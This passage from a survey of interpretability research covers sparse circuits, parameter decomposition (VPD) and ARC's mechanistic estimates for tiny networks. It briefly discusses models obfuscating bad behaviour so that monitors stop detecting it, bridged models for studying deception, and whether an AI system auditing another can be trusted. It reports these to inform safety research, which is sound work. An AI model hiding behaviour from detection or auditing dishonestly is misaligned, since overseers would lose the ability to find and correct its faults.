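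One way around this inefficiency is to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. The researchers trained a sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model at each layer. They trained these so that combinations of the two models would give nearly the same output as the dense model alone. In one test, the researchers gave both models text with a double quotation mark and changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to indicate a single one. When they used a bridge to apply this change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect.

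Gao and colleagues suggest building bridged models for narrow but important subjects, such as deception, and using them in safety cases. This would save a lot of computation, but Elhage and colleagues had considered explanations that cover only one type of input insufficient for safety.

The circuits also cover only chosen tasks, whereas Ryan Greenblatt had wanted explanations for random parts of a model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) comes closer to this by examining weights one at a time. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have an understandable role, far more than in dense models. It also counts zeros as trivially interpretable, which is reasonable, but in a model where 99.9% of the weights are zero, the share of all weights that researchers can explain is a poor measure of how well they understand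 the difficult ones.

### Gao's case for the ambitious goal

In December 2025, the same month as Google DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao defended the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He was giving his own opinion, not that of OpenAI's interpretability team.

Gao compares understanding a model's mechanisms to using a debugger. A programmer can look for a fault by adding commands that print a few values, running the program and guessing what happened, but this takes many attempts and can mislead. A debugger shows the program's internal state directly and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. He thinks understanding a model's mechanisms would similarly help researchers decide between explanations that fit the same behaviour, for example when judging whether a model is scheming. He also expects artificial general intelligence to look very different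 from current models, and developers who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working.

The DeepMind team had complained that nobody knew what a lower reconstruction error was good for. Gao replies that ambitious research can measure its progress well. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones simulated from their explanations, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit, and measure how much of the model's performance remains. He says all existing methods score "precisely zero" on the strongest tests researchers can think of, so researchers use weaker ones. He wants the field to value rigour more and to move to stricter tests as methods improve.

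Gao's main example of progress is a comparison with the indirect-object circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The circuit's 26 attention heads have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total. He says that weight-sparse models can do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He admits that the comparison is not quite fair, because Wang and colleagues explained an existing model, while OpenAI trained new ones to be easy to explain. His next goal is a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, which he thinks could teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

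### What would count as full understanding

One commenter on the essay asked what the goal was. If it was for a person to be able to answer any question about a model, the commenter thought it was impossible, because models inherit much of the detail of the world and nobody can hold all of it in mind. Having plenty of time for each question does not help, because to be certain of an answer, the person would still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model makes it wrong.

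The commenter then considered aiming for answers that are much more reliable than those of partial methods but still not certain. Self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer make even this difficult. The commenter also saw little reason to call such a goal ambitious rather than pragmatic, but liked most of the research and wanted it to continue, so the disagreement was mainly about the goal. The objection is stronger against enumerative safety than against Gao's debugger, since a debugger can be useful even if hidden structure remains.

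Another commenter argued that partial methods have a limited future. These methods find a signal of bad behaviour, and developers then try to remove the signal. This encourages obfuscation, in which a model keeps the behaviour but stops producing the signal. Someone who understood the whole mechanism could correct the cause instead. The commenter also thought that full understanding might be harder to evade, and that the field could plausibly achieve it given ten years and perhaps a lot of work by AI systems.

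This is a good reason to want full understanding, and Dario Amodei had described the same danger when he compared interpretability to a test set. But the objection remains that no person could hold the explanation in mind. A mathematician added in the comments that researchers might explain a model separately on many small sets of inputs and find that no single explanation covers them all. An auditor would then have to know that the sets together include every input that matters.

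### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition splits up the weights of an existing model, whereas OpenAI's method requires a new one. Researchers at Apollo Research developed the approach in 2025, and several of them continued it at Goodfire, an interpretability company. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the basic argument for looking for a model's mechanisms in its weights, which is that training writes them there.

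*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets out three requirements. The parts must add up to the original weights, the model should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each part should be simple. The basic parts are rank-one matrices, each of which reads the strength of one direction in its input and writes one direction to its output. A small example splits a matrix into two such parts:

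| | Reads | Writes | Output for input (3, 0) | Output for input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part A | First number | (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Part B | Second number | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Whole matrix | Both numbers | | (3, 3) | (0, 2) |

On the input (3, 0), researchers can remove part B without changing the result. In parameter decomposition, they look for parts that can be removed in this way on most inputs. The matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms in superposition.

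The most advanced version is adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced in April. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of parts plus a remainder Δ:

- original matrix: W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ
- altered matrix: W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + m₀Δ

A separate network estimates how important each part is on each token, from 0 to 1. The researchers can then lower the strength m of a part from 1 to anything no smaller than its importance, and the model's output should stay almost the same. The remainder always has an importance of zero. Training minimizes five losses:

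- the change in output when unimportant parts have random strengths;
- the change in output when an adversary chooses those strengths to do as much damage as possible;
- the total importance of all parts, so that the model needs few of them at a time;
- a penalty on parts that matter often, which discourages combining unrelated mechanisms in one part;
- the size of the remainder.

The adversary is the main improvement over the 2025 version. If one part adds 1 to a score and another subtracts 1, removing just one changes the score, but removing both does not. A test that removed all the "unimportant" parts at once would therefore miss them. Random strengths can also hide errors, because many small errors tend to cancel out.

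### A model with 67 million parameters

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split all 24 weight matrices, which contain about 28 million of the parameters, and left out the token embeddings. This produced about 10,000 active parts, of which the model needs about 205 on a typical token.

As OpenAI had done for GPT-4, they converted each loss into the share of training compute that reaches it:

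| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with any importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

OpenAI's dictionary had reached 10% when it replaced the activations of one layer, so 8% to 27% across all layers looks like progress. But these percentages also depend on how efficiently each company trained its model, and even 27% is far below the 90% Greenblatt had wanted. VPD reproduced the model better than transcoders did with the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both methods for the same objective, though VPD was then less sensitive to changes in the test.

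VPD can also explain some of what happens in attention layers, the biggest gap in Anthropic's attribution graphs. For example, two parts together capture the tendency of several heads to attend to the previous token. The team also traced how the model predicts a closing angle bracket and drew a graph with 14 parts. Removing two of these from the model lowered the bracket's probability from 55% to 5%. The full graph was far more complicated than the one they drew. Bushnaq and colleagues note that such graphs show where information flows but don't give the calculation.

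They also changed one part by hand to make the model complete emoticons with a surprised face, and it did. They had picked this task because it seemed to involve only a few parts. With 947 examples, an ordinary training method achieved a better balance between making this change and avoiding side effects.

### Can separate explanations be combined?

For enumerative safety, parameter decomposition has the advantage over a dictionary of latents that it can't leave out any weights, since the parts and the remainder add up exactly to the original matrices. Chris Olah had proposed studying weights because there are a finite number of them. Researchers still have to find out what each part does, and they judge its importance from sample text. Bushnaq and colleagues count a part as active if its average importance is above one in a million, so they would count a part as inactive if the model fully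 needed it on one token in ten million and nowhere else.

The larger hope is to explain the model on one input at a time and then combine the explanations. But someone could invent a separate set of weights for each training text that gives the right output on that text, and call these sets the model's parts. The explanation would be perfect on each text but amount to a lookup table. VPD rules this out by requiring that any combination of the parts that do not matter on an input can be included without harming the output. If that holds, researchers can combine the parts for two inputs and the result will still work on both.

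At present it holds only up to a point. When an adversary spent 20 steps searching for the worst strengths, the output differed moderately from the original (a KL divergence of 0.83, where 0 means no difference). The divergence rose to 25 with 160 steps and 40 with 320. Supposedly unimportant parts can therefore change the model's output drastically if someone searches for the right combination.

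The researchers propose requiring only enough robustness for the changes people are likely to make in practice. An adversary can exploit random noise in unused circuits, so a test that demanded perfect robustness would reject good explanations. Their standard is sensible for understanding or editing a model, but a proof that the model never does something has to account for that noise. Gross and colleagues had met the same obstacle in single-layer networks.

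In a May 2026 post, also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team wrote that the approach was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". When a reader asked about its limits, the reply was that VPD would struggle to separate many circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token.

Independent evidence from September was less encouraging. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested VPD on one matrix from each of three models. A language model saw four texts that activated the same part and one that did not, and had to pick the odd one out, which guessing would get right 20% of the time. With VPD's parts, the language model was right 37% of the time on GPT-2 small, 20% on Gemma 2 2B and 22% on Qwen 3 8B. With Cao and colleagues' own variant, which ties each part to a feature in the activations, it was right 68%, 62% and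 57% of the time.

People with a rival method ran these tests on single matrices, but VPD's designers had built it to split a whole model at once. The variant also no longer requires that the parts add up to the original weights or that they can be removed in any combination. Those requirements were the main reasons to expect that separate explanations could be combined. Without them, Cao and colleagues could split all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts and find several steps of the indirect-object circuit among those parts. The parts are easier to interpret, but they give weaker support for a claim about the whole model.

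### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

Even a network with 67 million parameters may be too large to start with. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC thought the field had spent too much effort partly understanding huge models and too little fully understanding slightly complicated ones.

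ARC's researchers think an explanation of a network should let someone estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without testing it on random inputs. They call this a mechanistic estimate and judge it in two ways.

The simpler way is to compare its error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. For example, if a network is right 95.3% of the time, an estimate from 10,000 random tests will typically be off by about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate that uses as much computation should be at least as close.

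The stricter way, surprise accounting, adds up the coincidences that an explanation relies on, measured in bits. A fact with a 50% chance of being true by luck adds one bit, and a fact with a one in 2,048 chance adds 11 bits, because 2,048 is 2 to the 11th power. The total also includes any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting its weights. An explanation that only checked a long list of cases would far exceed that limit.

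### The smallest network, step by step

The networks that ARC studied longest read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. The smallest of these has ten parameters and two hidden neurons, and reads only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it has to report which is smaller. ARC built a perfect version by hand that works like this:

1. After the first number, the neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀).
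2. After the second number, they hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁).
3. The first position gets a score of x₁ − x₀, and the second gets x₀ − x₁. The network reports the position with the higher score.

If the numbers are 5 and 3, the neurons hold 5 and 0 after the first number, then 0 and 2 after the second. The scores are −2 and 2, so the network correctly outputs the second position.

The trained network is slightly less tidy. The difference between its scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive coefficients whose values depend on which of six regions of the input plane the input falls in. In four regions, the answer is always right as long as the correct coefficient is larger. In the other two, the coefficients should be equal, and they agree to about one part in 2,048. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to what tests had shown. The calculation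 took a few operations, while random sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to be as accurate.

| What the explanation has to check | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten parameters | 10 |
| Whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in four regions | 4 |
| That they are almost equal in two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

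ARC thinks training plausibly needed about 40 bits of optimization to find these weights, so it counts the network as fully understood. But this method checks every region separately, and the number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length.

The largest network that ARC thought it "more-or-less" understood had 32 parameters and took three numbers as input. The researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and their method roughly matched sampling.

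The next network they studied closely has 432 parameters and reads ten numbers. They worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. For example, one tracks the largest number before the most recent one, or zero if those are all negative. This gave them the idea for a hand-built network with 22 neurons and 99% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. But most of the other 11 neurons have too many connections to separate in this way, and small errors in the approximations add up. Understanding some of the neurons did not give them a good estimate of the network's accuracy, so they published the problem as an open challenge.

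### Attempts since January 2026

Readers soon made some progress. One found a simple formula that closely predicts the activations of four neurons from the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest occurred. Another described how the network encodes positions as a spiral in its hidden state. In reply, this reader was asked to turn the account into a mechanistic estimate by deducing such patterns from the weights instead of observing them. The reader then worked out how the network behaves given which neurons are active at each step, but still did not produce an estimate that matched sampling.

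ARC's researchers had more success with a different problem. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies untrained networks with random weights. Sampling can be inefficient even for a single neuron. If the neuron's input follows the standard bell curve, its average output after a ReLU is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this to within 0.001 would typically take about 340,000 random samples.

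For a whole network, they start with the distribution of the inputs and approximate how each layer changes it. They track the averages, how the neurons vary together and, for more accuracy, how the distribution differs from a bell curve. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method beat sampling over a very wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was larger for rare events.

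This does not solve the AlgZoo challenge. In a wide random network, many small influences average out in predictable ways, but training creates structure that an estimate must account for. ARC has also run a competition on random networks, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, with more than $150,000 in prizes, according to the blogger jamesrahenry. In the abstract of an August 2026 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still describes matching sampling on tiny trained networks as a "practical intermediate target" that can be surprisingly difficult. There is no sign that anyone had solved the 432-parameter case by then.

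The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has an eventual aim that is related to enumerative safety but differs from it. *Competing with sampling* describes the goal as estimating how often a model would cause a catastrophe that is too rare to find by sampling. This requires a reliable catastrophe detector and a description of the inputs the model will receive. The result would be a very low probability of catastrophe on those inputs, not a guarantee for every possible input.

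ARC wants an algorithm to produce these estimates automatically, so no person would have to read the explanation, either. It calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not interpretability. The approach avoids the objection that nobody can hold a whole model in mind, but it also gives up the hope that a person reading a list would notice unexpected dangers.

### Whether AI researchers could finish the job

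Applying any of these methods to a large model would take an enormous amount of work. If a model had a million circuits as simple as those OpenAI studied, and each took a day to explain, one person would need about 4,000 working years. AI systems could do much of this work, and several of the groups are counting on that. Bushnaq and colleagues plan to use automated methods to trace more circuits. Gao and colleagues suspect that automation mainly lacks good basic units for describing a model, which sparse circuits could provide.

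By 2026, language models were doing part of the research. Cao and colleagues used them to write code, comment on methods, judge whether the parts the team found were interpretable, and help analyse data. One entrant in ARC's competition reported that language models had done almost all the work, including coming up with ideas and running experiments. The entrant had told them to start from Wu and colleagues' published algorithm, and they tried and rejected dozens of ideas while improving on it.

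The competition suits AI systems because a program can score each attempt. It is weaker evidence that they could discover how to interpret trained networks, since the entrant's models began with a method people had invented for untrained networks. Explanations in words are also harder to score. For example, when GPT-5 described the indirect-object circuit, it may have reproduced the published account from memory.

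Automation also brings back Olah's question of why anyone should trust an AI system to audit another. Tests that do not depend on the auditing system's honesty would help. If an AI system produced a mechanistic estimate, people could compare it with random tests on many networks, and if it proposed a circuit, they could try to break it with an adversary. Such checks would catch many false explanations but could not confirm an estimate for events too rare to sample. For those, people would have to trust the method or have a proof that it works.
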